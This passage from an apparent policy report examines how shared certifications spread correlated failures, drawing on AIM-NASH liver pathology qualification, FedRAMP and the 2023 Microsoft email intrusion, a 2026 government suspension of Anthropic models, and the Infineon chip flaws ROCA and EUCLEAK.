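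The EMA's decision lets its committee accept evidence from the tool as scientifically valid in future applications. The FDA's decision has the same effect as its qualification of any other biomarker.

### A locked version and no way to approve changes

The EMA's qualification is valid only for AIM-NASH in its current locked state. The context of use names the scanner but gives no software version number, so a sponsor has to work out from the accompanying papers which version the EMA meant. The opinion lists software changes up to version 1.4, all of which PathAI classed as low-risk. The published manual is for version 1.5.

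PathAI decides whether a change is minor or major, and a major change requires new validation. Its examples of major changes include new features, different equipment, a launch in another country and security changes. An online service needs regular security updates, so how often the tool is revalidated depends on how strictly the company applies its list. PathAI told the EMA in 2023 that it had no specific plans to develop the tool further.

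The EMA has no procedure for approving a change to a qualified tool. For drugs, a company can apply for a variation to an existing approval, but nothing similar exists for qualifications. The agency's solution is to pass the work to the companies that use the tool. A company applying to sell a drug in the EU has to document:

- every change to AIM-NASH between the qualification request and its use in the trial, however small
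- the combined effect of those changes
- how well the tool continued to perform.

The EMA also advises sponsors to check whether the drug's effect looks different when they use the tool's scores instead of the pathologists' scores for the rejected slides.

This brings back some of the duplication that qualification was meant to remove. If forty sponsors use the next version of AIM-NASH, the EMA may receive the same account of the changes forty times and assess it separately in each application. The agency recognises the problem and suggests that PathAI apply for a new qualification if major changes accumulate. But the first qualification took more than four years, so PathAI has a reason not to update the tool even when it could be improved.

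The model's performance can change even if the model itself is not updated, because patients, stains and scanners change. The EMA warns that models can degrade in this way and says there is no settled method yet for managing it. PathAI plans to compare the tool's scores with those of expert panels during trials, collect extra cases at the rare stages, and report significant changes to the agency. Sponsors in the middle of a trial would also need to know about these changes, but the plan the EMA describes does not include notifying them directly.

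### Who can use it and on what terms

As Reuters reported, any drug programme may use the tool for the qualified purpose, but in practice sponsors must go through PathAI, which runs AIM-NASH on its own platform and limits access to authorised users. PathAI's product page, *AI-based MASH Scoring*, gives no price and invites sponsors to contact the company. The page labels the tool, now sold as AIM-MASH AI Assist, for research use only, so doctors cannot use it to diagnose patients.

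A company partway through a three-year trial cannot easily switch suppliers, because it would have measured its patients differently before and after treatment. Unless its contract allows it, the company also cannot keep its own copy running if PathAI raises its prices or closes the service. PathAI intends its contracts to let it monitor how the tool performs in each trial, so PathAI would see results across trials that no single sponsor can see.

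### How one reader's errors spread

Suppose that 40% of patients truly improve on a drug and 20% on a placebo. A reader with 80% sensitivity reports improvement in 80% of the patients who improved. With 90% specificity, it also wrongly reports improvement in 10% of those who did not. If the true response rate is p, the reported rate is

$$0.8p + 0.1(1-p).$$

This gives 38% on the drug and 24% on the placebo, so a true effect of 20 percentage points appears as 14. In general, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by a factor of sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.7 here.

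The two percentages are assumptions, not measurements of AIM-NASH, but the fibrosis results suggest how such an error could arise. A patient who improves from stage 2 to stage 1 counts as improved only if the second biopsy is scored below stage 2. Users of the tool scored 45% of stage 1 biopsies at stage 2 or above. Manual scoring did so for at most 40%, since 60% of manual scores were exactly right. If the same rates held within a trial, the tool would miss many real improvements from stage 2 to stage 1, somewhat more than manual scoring would. Consistently scoring one stage too high would do less damage, because the error would largely cancel when the trial compared the two biopsies.

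A smaller effect takes more patients to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the true 20-point difference, a trial needs about 80 patients in each group. With the flawed reader it would need about 170, and with only 80 its chance of success would fall to just under half. If ten companies each tested an equally good drug in a trial of that size with the flawed reader, about five would succeed instead of eight. Each of the other five would probably conclude that its drug had failed.

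If every trial used its own panel of human readers, the average loss might be just as large, but the panels would make different errors. One trial might report an 11-point effect and another 18, which would give people a reason to check the readers. With a shared tool, the trials would tend towards the same 14 points, and the agreement would look like confirmation. One advantage of sharing is that the trials still rank the drugs correctly if every effect shrinks by the same factor.

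An error can make a useless drug look effective only if it affects the treated and placebo groups differently. Suppose a drug changes how liver tissue looks under the microscope without healing it, and the reader's specificity falls from 90% to 80% in treated patients. If 20% of patients truly improve in each group, the trial reports 32% on the drug and 24% on the placebo, an 8-point benefit that does not exist. Every drug that worked in the same way could show the same false benefit. Some evidence suggests that AIM-NASH does not have this problem. The three drugs in the main study belong to different classes from those in the tool's training data, and in the two trials that recorded when each biopsy was taken, the tool did about as well before treatment as after it. Neither result covers a new type of drug.

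### What the pathologist can catch

The pathologist is a good safeguard against some failures, such as a badly stained slide or a second liver disease, but a weak one against a consistent error of one stage, because only a two-stage disagreement triggers a review. In the main study, pathologists disagreed with the tool by one stage in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and by two stages in fewer than 2%. Removing the pathologist also had little effect on agreement, changing kappa by at most 0.017 (last column of the results table).

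Adding more pathologists would not help much if they all started from the tool's score. When several pathologists used AIM-NASH on the same roughly 79 slides, the kappa between them was at least 0.9 for every feature. Without the tool, it ranged from about zero to 0.74. The tool's users agree partly because they all accepted the same score, so their errors will be highly correlated.

The one-stage disagreements could still reveal a bias, even though no single case led to a correction. This would happen if pathologists in many trials wanted to score early fibrosis one stage lower than the tool did. PathAI says it will track both one-point and two-point disagreements. The check the EMA recommends to sponsors is weaker, because it covers only the rejected slides. A better check would have a panel score a random sample of biopsies without seeing the tool's scores.

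### Re-scoring finished trials

PathAI and its partners also ran the tool on biopsies from five finished trials, without a pathologist, and compared the results with the original ones. In a phase 2 trial of pegbelfermin, the drug's effect was statistically significant with the tool but not with manual scoring. In a semaglutide trial, the tool measured an effect that rose more regularly with dose, but was smaller at the lower doses than manual scoring had found. The results of a phase 3 trial of resmetirom were similar with both methods. The EMA found this reassuring because the differences went in both directions and showed no sign of systematic bias.

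Re-scoring is weak evidence because it compares one imperfect reader with another. In the phase 2 trial of resmetirom, the central pathologist found that disease activity had improved by at least two points in 56% of patients on the drug and 26% on placebo. AIM-NASH found 41% and 19%. A tool that missed about a quarter of real improvements and reported no false ones would produce those figures. But a second pathologist's figures, 42% and 19%, nearly matched the tool's, so the first pathologist may have been too generous, and the trial cannot show which pathologist was right.

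PathAI's *A New Path Forward* describes WAYFIND, a phase 2 trial of semaglutide with two other drugs in patients with cirrhosis. The combination missed the trial's main goal with manual scoring but met it with AIM-NASH. PathAI concludes that the trial would have succeeded if it had planned to use AIM-NASH from the start. That may be true of the statistical test, but it doesn't show whether the patients' livers improved. Manual scoring may have hidden a useful treatment, or AIM-NASH may have scored the slides wrongly, a mistake that could recur in other cirrhosis trials. Following patients to see who develops liver failure would answer this better than scoring the slides again.

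### Rival measures

An independent check on AIM-NASH would need a tool with different weaknesses. The best-documented candidate is qFibrosis, from the Singapore company HistoIndex. It uses laser imaging of unstained tissue, so a fault in staining would not affect it, and it measures scarring on a continuous scale instead of in five stages. HistoIndex's *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI)* (2021), which opened its application to the FDA, includes results from the same phase 2 resmetirom trial. Measured with qFibrosis, scarring improved by at least one point in 32% of patients on the drug and 12% on placebo, whereas pathologists found 29% and 23%. A gap that large would be worth investigating in any trial that used both methods. However, qFibrosis is not fully independent of AIM-NASH, because HistoIndex also checked its measurements against pathologists' scores. It measures only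 scarring, so it could not replace AIM-NASH for the other three features.

PathAI also sells AIM-MASH+, which gives scores without a pathologist, and suggests using those scores to confirm a pathologist's reading. That is reasonable if the pathologist worked unaided, but if the pathologist used AIM-NASH, both scores would come from the same company's AI, the same slides and the same type of scanner, and might well share the same errors.

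A measure that needs no biopsy would be more independent, because it avoids the slides, the scanner and the pathologists' scoring scale. One candidate is liver stiffness, measured by elastography. In August 2025 the FDA accepted a letter of intent for its use as a surrogate endpoint in MASH patients with moderate to advanced scarring but no cirrhosis (FDA, 2025). It is still at the first stage of qualification.

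## FedRAMP, one security authorisation reused across US agencies

US government agencies depend on hundreds of cloud services, from email to AI coding tools, which run on the providers' computers and are reached over the internet. Each agency is responsible for the security of what it uses. Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), an independent assessor examines a service's security once, and every agency can reuse the result. FedRAMP is much larger than the FDA's qualification programme. Its public marketplace listed 557 certified services in November 2026, while the FDA had qualified 11 biomarkers by the start of that year.

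FedRAMP began with a 2011 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. Congress wrote it into law in December 2022, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Codified* (2023) explains. The FedRAMP Authorization Act places the programme in the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's buying, and calls for a "standardized, reusable approach" to assessing cloud services that handle unclassified information.

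### From assessment to public listing

A provider first picks a security level that reflects how much harm a breach could do, then documents how it meets the requirements for that level. FedRAMP takes most of these requirements from a NIST catalogue of security controls, such as those for access, logging and encryption. An assessor that FedRAMP recognises tests the controls, and the documents and test results form the authorisation package. On the traditional route, called Rev5, one agency reviews the package and authorises the service for its own use. FedRAMP also reviews the package and lists the service in its marketplace, and other agencies can then rely on the same package.

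In May 2026 FedRAMP replaced "authorization" with "certification" and renamed its impact levels classes A to D. Both words refer to what this report calls a determination.

FedRAMP requires continuous monitoring and notice of significant changes instead of a strict version lock. Cloud providers change their software so often that a certificate covering only the version examined would expire within days. FedRAMP's approach avoids the problem that left the EMA without a way to approve a new version of AIM-NASH, but an agency has to rely on the provider's later reports as well as on the original examination.

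The marketplace now gives agencies better warning of problems. According to FedRAMP's record of changes, since July 2026 each product page has shown the product's certification history and clearly marked when the provider is under a corrective action plan. With a new status, "In Remediation", agencies can see that a certified service has a problem before FedRAMP decides whether to revoke its certification. Since November, product pages have also listed the outside services each product depends on and marked which are certified. An agency that buys three certified products can therefore check whether all three rely on the same supplier.

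### The presumption of adequacy

The FedRAMP Authorization Act tries to stop agencies from repeating security assessments. The FDA's biomarker qualification faces an equivalent problem, since it loses much of its value if review divisions ask for the evidence again. Under section 3613 of title 44 of the U.S. Code (Justia, *Roles and responsibilities of agencies*, 2023), an agency must check whether a service already has a FedRAMP authorisation before starting its own process. It must also reuse existing assessments as far as practicable (Inside Government Contracts, 2023). The law presumes that the assessment in a FedRAMP package is adequate for the agency's own authorisation, and an agency that finds the package missing or seriously deficient must record its reasons.

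The presumption covers the assessment, but each agency still issues its own authorisation to operate, the formal decision to accept the risk of running a system. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the section, the agency remains bound by the government's general information-security law and may add requirements where it can show a need. The agency must also make decisions that an assessor could not make for it, such as which data to put into the service, which staff get access and who monitors the logs.

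Suppose a full assessment takes 1,000 hours and an agency needs another 100 to settle these remaining questions. Forty agencies that each did everything themselves would spend 44,000 hours. If they shared one assessment, they would spend 5,000. If ten of them distrusted it and repeated the assessment, the total would rise to 15,000, still well below 44,000. An agency that relied on the certificate alone would also save the last 100 hours, but only by skipping the questions about its own data and users.

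### Growth and the 20x redesign

FedRAMP was slow for most of its history. GSA (2025) reported a record 114 authorisations in the fiscal year to July 2025, more than double the number in the whole of the previous year. FedRAMP (2025) gave 118 for the same period, perhaps because it included four services that had just passed through a new pilot scheme, which GSA mentioned separately. The total was 502 in spring 2026, when FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, told MeriTalk that the programme was supposed to grow to thousands within a few years. It had added another 55 services by late November. At that pace, it would take well over a decade to reach even 2,000.

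The director's hopes rest on FedRAMP 20x, a redesign that began in March 2025. It replaces much of the written documentation with automated checks. A provider shows that it meets a list of Key Security Indicators, and its own tools can run many of the tests repeatedly and report the results. According to ExecutiveGov, GSA said this could cut most approval times from months or years to weeks.

The second pilot phase drew 14 qualifying submissions. FedRAMP (2026) approved the first group on 6 March 2026 and six more providers by 27 April. New rules opened 20x to more providers in June, as FedScoop reported in *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services*. The first full certification at class C followed in November, and by then 37 services had some form of 20x certification.

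On 17 July 2026, FedRAMP stopped publishing figures on how often agencies reuse each certification, so outsiders can no longer see which services the most agencies depend on, or where a missed fault would do the most damage. The government can still count reuse, because each agency has to send GSA a copy of its authorisation letter.

### AI services

In August 2025 FedRAMP published criteria for giving AI services priority in its review queue, and in September it put OpenAI's ChatGPT on the priority list. A place on the list speeds up the review but is not an authorisation. The second 20x pilot was open to prioritised AI services and a few other groups. By November 2026 the marketplace's recent additions included the search service Perplexity and three AI coding tools, Cursor, Replit and Factory. The marketplace has also listed services still under review, so a listing does not prove that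 a service has passed.

For an AI product, FedRAMP examines whether outsiders can break into the service and whether the provider protects the agency's data. It does not establish that the model gives correct answers, though buyers may assume it does. The EMA did try to establish this for AIM-NASH. An agency that wants to use a certified chatbot to sort benefit claims would still have to test how well it sorts them.

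### The 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email cloud

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that investigators link to China read email in Microsoft's Exchange Online, a service many agencies shared. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that the government set up to investigate major incidents. The group got into accounts at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. Victims included the State and Commerce Departments, the Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

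When a user logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a digital pass that the email service accepts as proof of who the user is, and signs it with a secret key. The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so it could make its own tokens. That key should have worked only for consumer accounts, such as personal Outlook mail. But Microsoft had not properly updated the software that checks tokens, and the email service accepted the key's signature for work accounts too. The key and the software flaw together let the group open essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

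Microsoft planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021 but delayed, and later that year it stopped replacing consumer keys altogether after a manual change contributed to a large outage. It had no alarm for keys that were too old. When the Board reported, Microsoft still did not know how the group had got the key.

This was a common-mode fault that did much less damage than it could have. Every customer was exposed, but the intruders wanted to read particular people's mail and had reason to avoid detection. An attacker who wanted to delete mail could have used the same fault against far more organisations.

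### How one customer found it

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. It had written its own alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which looked for odd patterns in a log of who had opened which mailbox. On 15 and 16 June the department saw anomalies and contacted Microsoft. The alert had raised false alarms before, but staff investigated anyway. Microsoft then traced the other victims and disabled the key on 24 June.

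The log was available only to customers who paid for a premium licence. FedRAMP's presumption would have let the department rely on the existing assessment alone, but the department did extra monitoring, which protected everyone else too. One user's complaint can thus help all users of a shared product, as Hedden and Raghavan suggested for hiring algorithms, provided that enough users can see what is happening. If each of the 22 organisations had an independent one-in-ten chance of spotting the intruders, the chance that at least one would spot them is $1-0.9^{22}$, or about 90%. If only five had bought the log, and the others had no chance of spotting the intruders without it, the figure falls to about 41%. The Board therefore recommended that FedRAMP require providers to give customers such logs at no extra charge.

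Warning the victims was difficult even after Microsoft knew who they were, because some took the notices for spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought Microsoft's email asking him to change his password looked fraudulent, and he learned from the FBI about a month later that someone had broken into his account.

### What the authorisation had not examined

A FedRAMP assessment shows that a service met the government's list of requirements. The Board found that the list did not consistently require sound practices for managing keys or issuing tokens. A provider could therefore meet the requirements and still sign tokens with a seven-year-old key. The weak key also belonged to the consumer system, and an agency reading about the security of its work email would have had little reason to ask about that system.

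With a better list, assessors would probably have caught part of the problem. An assessor can easily check a key's age, and the Board concluded that regular replacement would have made the 2016 key useless by 2023. But the group might have stolen a newer key instead, since nobody knows how it obtained the old one. The token-checking flaw was harder to find because someone would have had to think to try a consumer key on a work account.

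Other large providers had already limited how far a single theft could spread. The Board's comparison shows that cloud services with similar functions can have quite different weaknesses.

| Design choice | Microsoft in 2023 | Another provider |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising genuine tokens | Accepted tokens it had never issued | Google records the credentials it issues, as far as possible, and checks against the record |
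| Customers exposed by one stolen key | All consumer customers and, through the flaw, business customers | Amazon and Oracle give each customer separate keys |
| Replacing old keys | By hand for consumer accounts, then not at all | Google replaces keys automatically where it can |

Giving each customer a separate key does the most to limit a failure to one customer. A thief who steals one customer's key gets only that customer's data, even though all the customers use the same product.

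Microsoft used several software libraries to check tokens, which made it harder to check them correctly and slowed the repair. The Board wanted each provider to use the same library across all its services. Variety inside a product can create more places for mistakes without providing a backup for any of them, whereas two separate email systems would let an agency keep working when one fails.

For FedRAMP, the Board recommended periodically re-examining older authorisations, starting with widely used and sensitive services, and having government security experts conduct special reviews in especially serious cases. This would focus the most effort where a fault would affect the most agencies. The automated checks in FedRAMP 20x address a different weakness, because they can show every day that a provider still meets a requirement. They would not have exposed a fault that no requirement mentioned.

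### Losing a model overnight

All users of a shared component can also fail together if they lose access to it, even when nothing is wrong with its output. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to bar all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's two most advanced models. The ban included foreign nationals living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company cut off all users because the order took effect at once and it could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time.

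The government feared that hostile users could get around Fable's safeguards and reach the hacking abilities of the underlying model, Mythos. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the known technique was narrow and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. It objected that this evidence did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the government had also wanted to block the model for Americans, and had used export controls because they would have that effect.

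Whoever was right about the danger, customers had no warning of the order and no published rule from which to predict it. The administration has still not released its framework for reviewing advanced models, so outsiders do not know which models it covers (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model quickly, but wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts when that happens.

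FedRAMP's finding that a service is secure does not oblige anyone to keep supplying it, or permit an agency to keep using it after being ordered to stop. In February, for example, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

### What dependent users did

The best-documented response was to move to an older model from the same company. On 12 June, GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 across its coding assistant Copilot, three days after adding it, and kept the other Claude models running. Cosmic, which sells website-management software, switched every customer's automated agents from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8. Spiro (2026) says in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that none of the agents stopped working. This is the company's own account in a piece promoting its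 product, but the method is plausible because Opus was still available and Cosmic could change the model without rewriting code.

More than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban. In a letter reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, they complained that the ban had taken the best models away from people who defend computer systems. Those users had the most to lose from a substitute, because they had wanted the new models for abilities that the older ones lacked. None of these accounts measures how much work stopped.

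Loss of access is easier to respond to than a silent error because everyone knows about it immediately, and a user with a fallback can switch the same day. In the AIM-NASH example, by contrast, the sponsors could run a whole trial without learning that their reader was biased.

A fallback model from the same provider protects against problems with the main model, but not against problems that affect the whole provider. If a firm expects to lose its main model for ten days a year, eight because of the model and two because of the provider, the fallback covers only the eight days. The June directive named two models, so Opus was enough as a fallback. The February order covered everything Anthropic made, so Opus would not have helped a federal agency.

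A backup model from another company protects against more kinds of failure, but the US government has power over all the American developers. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it did not get approval for a broad release until July. A customer who had planned to replace Fable 5 with GPT-5.6 would have had to wait for that model too and use an older one in the meantime.

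Anthropic restored access in stages. On 26 June the government let it give Mythos 5 back to what the company called a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the group at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Other customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, after more than 18 days without it.

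Anthropic announced that the restored Fable 5 would hand some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to Opus 4.8, according to RANE (2026). For most customers this was an inconvenience at worst. But if a regulator had certified Fable 5 in early June under a version lock, the service that returned in July under the same name would have needed a new examination. Opus would have needed one too, so a firm that could use only certified models would have had nothing to switch to in June unless the certificate also covered Opus.

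## Infineon's cryptographic library, a flaw repeated across certified products

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, identity cards and passport chips. An independent laboratory tests the product, and a national agency issues the certificate. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) counted 5,394 certified products by November 2023, most of which had cost hundreds of thousands of euros to evaluate.

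FedRAMP lets many agencies rely on one assessment of a service. A Common Criteria certificate can also serve as the basis for another company's certificate, so a fault in one chip can end up in dozens of separately certified products. This happened twice with code from the German chip maker Infineon.

### How one certificate builds on another

An applicant first writes a security target, a document that defines the product and its claimed protections. A laboratory then checks those claims at one of seven evaluation assurance levels, each higher level requiring more evidence. A separate scale from 1 to 5 rates how hard the laboratory looks for weaknesses an attacker could exploit. Almost all smartcards have certificates at assurance level 4 or above.

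An identity card has at least two layers, a chip and the card maker's own software running on it. The chip often comes with a cryptographic library, the code that generates keys and signs data. In a composite evaluation, a laboratory usually examines the chip first. The card maker then only has to show that its software uses the chip as the chip maker's instructions require, without proving again that the chip is secure.

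Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) certified one Infineon chip in April 2026. The certificate covers only the specified version of the chip and expires after five years. BSI's *Certification Report EUCC-3087-2026-04-0004* (2026) applies only if users follow the instructions. Because attack methods improve, BSI recommends reassessing the chip regularly, for instance every year, if other certificates build on it.

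The German and Dutch schemes also require a fresh evaluation of the oldest certificate in a composite chain every 18 months. Janovsky and colleagues found that 1% of Dutch smartcard certificates and 23% of German ones relied on something older than that. Unpublished reassessments may explain some of these cases.

### A few chips under many products

Janovsky's team at Masaryk University built a tool called sec-certs that reads public certification documents and records which products refer to which others. About 62% of smartcard products reuse another certified component, compared with 12% of related devices and 3% of all other products. The average smartcard relies on nearly two other certified products.

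Those references lead to a small number of chips. In November 2023, the ten most relied-on products supported 23% of all smartcards with a valid certificate, and the equivalent share had been above 10% since 2004. (The paper's abstract applies the 10% to all certified products, but it was measured on smartcards.) The most relied-on product, an Infineon chip with the library version that contained the 2017 flaw, supported 77 others.

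A reference to a chip does not prove that a flaw in the chip would spread to the product that refers to it. When the team checked 245 references by hand, 69% were from products that used the whole component. The others shared only some parts with it, reused its test results or were newer versions of it. The team left out the largest cluster, of 707 products, because it was too big to check. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) notes that large card makers such as Thales and IDEMIA usually write their own cryptographic libraries. Their cards can use an Infineon chip without running Infineon's faulty code.

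### The weak RSA keys of 2017

RSA is a widely used method for encryption and digital signatures. Each user has a public key, which anyone may see, and a private key, which stays on the card. The public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers, and the method is safe only if nobody can work out the primes from that product. Infineon's library chose primes with a particular structure, which made finding them practical for common key lengths.

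An attacker could work out a private key from anywhere, using only the public key and enough computing power. Breaking a 1,024-bit key cost at most $76 in rented computing, and a 2,048-bit key about $40,000, according to *Public disclosure* by CRoCS, the Masaryk University laboratory that helped discover the flaw. Every RSA key an affected chip generated was weak. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, 2017) estimated that at least tens of millions of devices had the flaw.

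The flaw had been in certified devices since at least 2012. The security company RSA's blog post *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017) called it subtle and noted that the chip had passed at level 5+, "a pretty extensive certification". Yet the discoverers found the flaw by generating large numbers of keys on smartcards and studying their statistical properties, without needing to take a chip apart or see its code.

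### Estonia's identity cards

Estonians use their identity cards to sign documents and vote online. The researchers who found the flaw told Infineon in the first week of February 2017, but Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) learned of it only on 30 August, when the researchers contacted it directly (RIA's *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017)).

An earlier warning had not been specific enough. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes a memo that Austria sent to all EU members on 20 June. It named two affected products and the company that had assembled them, but not Infineon. Someone who looked up the two products' certificates could have traced them to two Infineon chip certificates, and from there to more than a hundred other products. Estonia's card would not have been among them, because it used a different chip with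 the same library. Only a search for every chip with that library version would have found it.

On 3 November Estonia suspended the digital certificates that let people use the affected cards online. RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* gives the number as 760,000 and reports no known case of misuse. The cards remained valid as identity documents. The mass failure therefore came from the government's preventive suspension rather than from any known attack. Lupa.cz's *Zranitelnost ROCA co se deje se slovenskymi a estonskymi e obcankami* (2017) reports that Slovakia also revoked the certificates on its cards.

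Estonia had a fallback in Mobile-ID, a system that runs on a phone's SIM card and did not have the flaw. Cards from before October 2014 used a different chip and were also unaffected. ERR News' *Potential security risk could affect 750* (2017) reported in September that the government was advising people to sign up for Mobile-ID.

The government could also repair cards remotely. The update replaced RSA with elliptic-curve cryptography, which the chips already supported. According to the Estonian technology company Cybernetica, choosing this solution was quick, mainly because there were few alternatives. Most of the time went on developing and testing the new software and on preparing banks and other online services to accept the new keys. By 22 December people had renewed 352,000 cards, about 268,000 of them from home. But RIA's *Half of the suspended ID-cards have been renewed* (2017) also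 counted about 220,000 cards that people had used electronically that year but not yet renewed.

Estonia's later review of the incident recommended depending less on a single digital identity platform. It also advised planning for the replacement of cryptographic algorithms when choosing a new platform (quoted in Schneier on Security, *Lessons Learned from the Estonian National ID Security Flaw*, 2017).

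### The leak disclosed in 2024

In 2017 CRoCS suggested elliptic curves as one workaround for the RSA flaw, after finding no weakness in how Infineon's chips generated elliptic-curve keys. But Infineon's elliptic-curve code had a separate flaw in how it signed data, which Roche, of the French security firm NinjaLab, disclosed in September 2024.

Secure code should take the same time whatever secret it processes. One step in Infineon's signing code took slightly longer for some secret values than for others, and the differences showed up in the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Infineon masked the secret during this step, but the mask was too small, so someone who measured the emissions could recover the private key.

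Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5, a popular device for logging in to online accounts, and on an older smartcard. Tests on two newer Infineon products gave strong signs of the same leak, and Roche suspects it affects every Infineon security chip running the company's library. Infineon did not clearly confirm or deny this but wrote a patch. Roche did not test passports, car systems or other products that may use the library. BSI has said the German identity card is not vulnerable.

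| | Weak RSA keys, disclosed 2017 | Signing leak, disclosed 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker needed | A public key and computing power | The device itself, special equipment and expertise |
| Reach of an attack | Many victims, from a distance | One device at a time |
| In certified products since | 2012 or earlier | About 2010 |
| Who found it | University researchers studying keys | An independent researcher measuring chips |

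The 2024 attack was hard to carry out. The attacker had to obtain the device, open it, measure it with equipment costing about €10,000, and analyse the results with custom software. If the account also had a password, the attacker needed that too. The measurements gave access to only one account, because these devices use a different key for each. NinjaLab therefore advised people to keep using the affected devices, which protect against phishing, a much more common danger.

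Millions of devices may have had the same leak, but an attacker would have had to steal and open them one by one. That limited the harm the shared fault could do and made the devices unlikely to fail together. The 2017 flaw was much closer to a common-mode failure, because one attacker could have worked through a long list of public keys.

### Why about 80 evaluations missed the leak

Infineon's chips and the leaking part of the library went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations between 2010 and 2024, each at one of the two highest levels of vulnerability analysis. If the evaluations had been independent and each had a 10% chance of finding the leak, the chance of all 80 missing it would have been $0.9^{80}$, or about 1 in 4,600.

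But the evaluations were not independent. Roche lists 77 certificates for only 19 chip models. Many of those certificates are renewals, which can reuse earlier work. The German report of 2026, for example, states that BSI reused specific results from the previous evaluation of the same chip. Janovsky and colleagues note that the same laboratory usually carries out both the first evaluation and the later ones. Even programs written by separate teams tend to share some errors, and these evaluations had far more in common than such programs do.

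Different laboratories would probably have missed some of the same weaknesses anyway, because they work from common guidance on how to attack smartcards. Experts outside the laboratories also thought the mathematical procedure that leaked was fairly safe. Roche quotes a 2020 paper that found no published attack of this type on the procedure, and believes *EUCLEAK* is the first. An evaluator who noticed the varying times could have concluded they were harmless.

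A simple model shows how much a shared blind spot matters. Suppose that the laboratories' common methods cannot reveal a fraction $q$ of flaws, and that each evaluation has a chance $p$ of finding any other flaw. The share of flaws that survive $n$ evaluations is

$$q + (1-q)(1-p)^n.$$

If both $q$ and $p$ are 10%, then 11.3% of flaws survive 40 evaluations and 10.02% survive 80. More evaluations of the same kind cannot bring the figure below 10%. But a single evaluation by a different method, with a 10% chance of finding the hidden flaws, would lower it by about one percentage point, which is close to the reduction from the last 40 ordinary evaluations combined.

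The 2017 team and Roche each found an Infineon flaw without the source code, which certification laboratories can read. The team studied the keys that the cards produced. Roche worked out the design from measurements over two years, with long breaks, and abandoned the project in 2023 before trying again. An evaluator with many other things to test could easily have stopped at that point.

The laboratories' incentives may also have contributed. Product makers pay for their own evaluations, which, as Janovsky and colleagues argue, gives laboratories a reason to pass products that should fail. Outsiders cannot tell whether this mattered here because the test results are confidential. The leak could have survived because no laboratory looked for it, or because one saw it and judged it harmless. Public test records would help to distinguish these explanations, which call for different remedies.

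Evaluation still has some value. Janovsky and colleagues compared certificates with a US database of known vulnerabilities and found that products with higher assurance levels tended to have less severe flaws, though not noticeably fewer. The correlation between assurance level and severity was modest, at −0.28, and may partly reflect differences in the kinds of product that seek high levels. The comparison excluded smartcards because the database linked only two distinct flaws to them.

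### Repairs and recertification

Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, was already replacing Infineon's library with its own when Roche contacted it in April 2024, and it released the change on 6 May. But owners cannot update a YubiKey's software, so every key that shipped with an earlier version still has the leak. Roche expects most other products with Infineon's library to keep the leak too, because manufacturers usually can't update the library once a device is in use.

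Infineon had a working patch by late July 2024 and offered Roche a patched chip to test. Roche declined because the repair would be hard to verify without the source code, and left the testing to the certification laboratories. The repair would therefore go through the same process that had missed the leak, although this time the evaluators knew where to look.

As far as NinjaLab knew, the patch had not passed an evaluation when the leak became public in September. A manufacturer that had to use certified code could either use the old version, which was certified but had a known flaw, or wait for the patch to be certified. A version lock stops untested changes from reaching users, but in this case it could also delay a repair.

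Later in 2024, BSI issued three new certificates for Infineon chips that protect keys inside computers, this time with updated software. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, the agency said some other products could be updated, while others might need "risk management". That could mean restricting how people use a product, replacing it early or accepting the risk.

A new certificate can still cover old code. The April 2026 certificate covers a new version of the elliptic-curve library and two older versions, 3.03.003 and 3.04.001, that Roche had listed for the same chip in 2024. Infineon revised the manuals for all three in November 2025, so the older versions may be safe if card makers follow new instructions. The public report does not discuss the leak, so a card maker would have to check the manuals or the confidential evaluation report to find out.

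### Tracing affected products through public certificates

Public certificates made it much easier to find out who was affected by the two flaws, though they prevented neither. The US vulnerability database's entry for the 2017 flaw mentioned only chips for computers, not smartcards. A text search of the Common Criteria website for the faulty library's version number returned 32 certificates. The sec-certs tool linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 more that referred to those 16. These 119 still needed checking, because the tool could not yet tell whether a product used the faulty component or only mentioned it.

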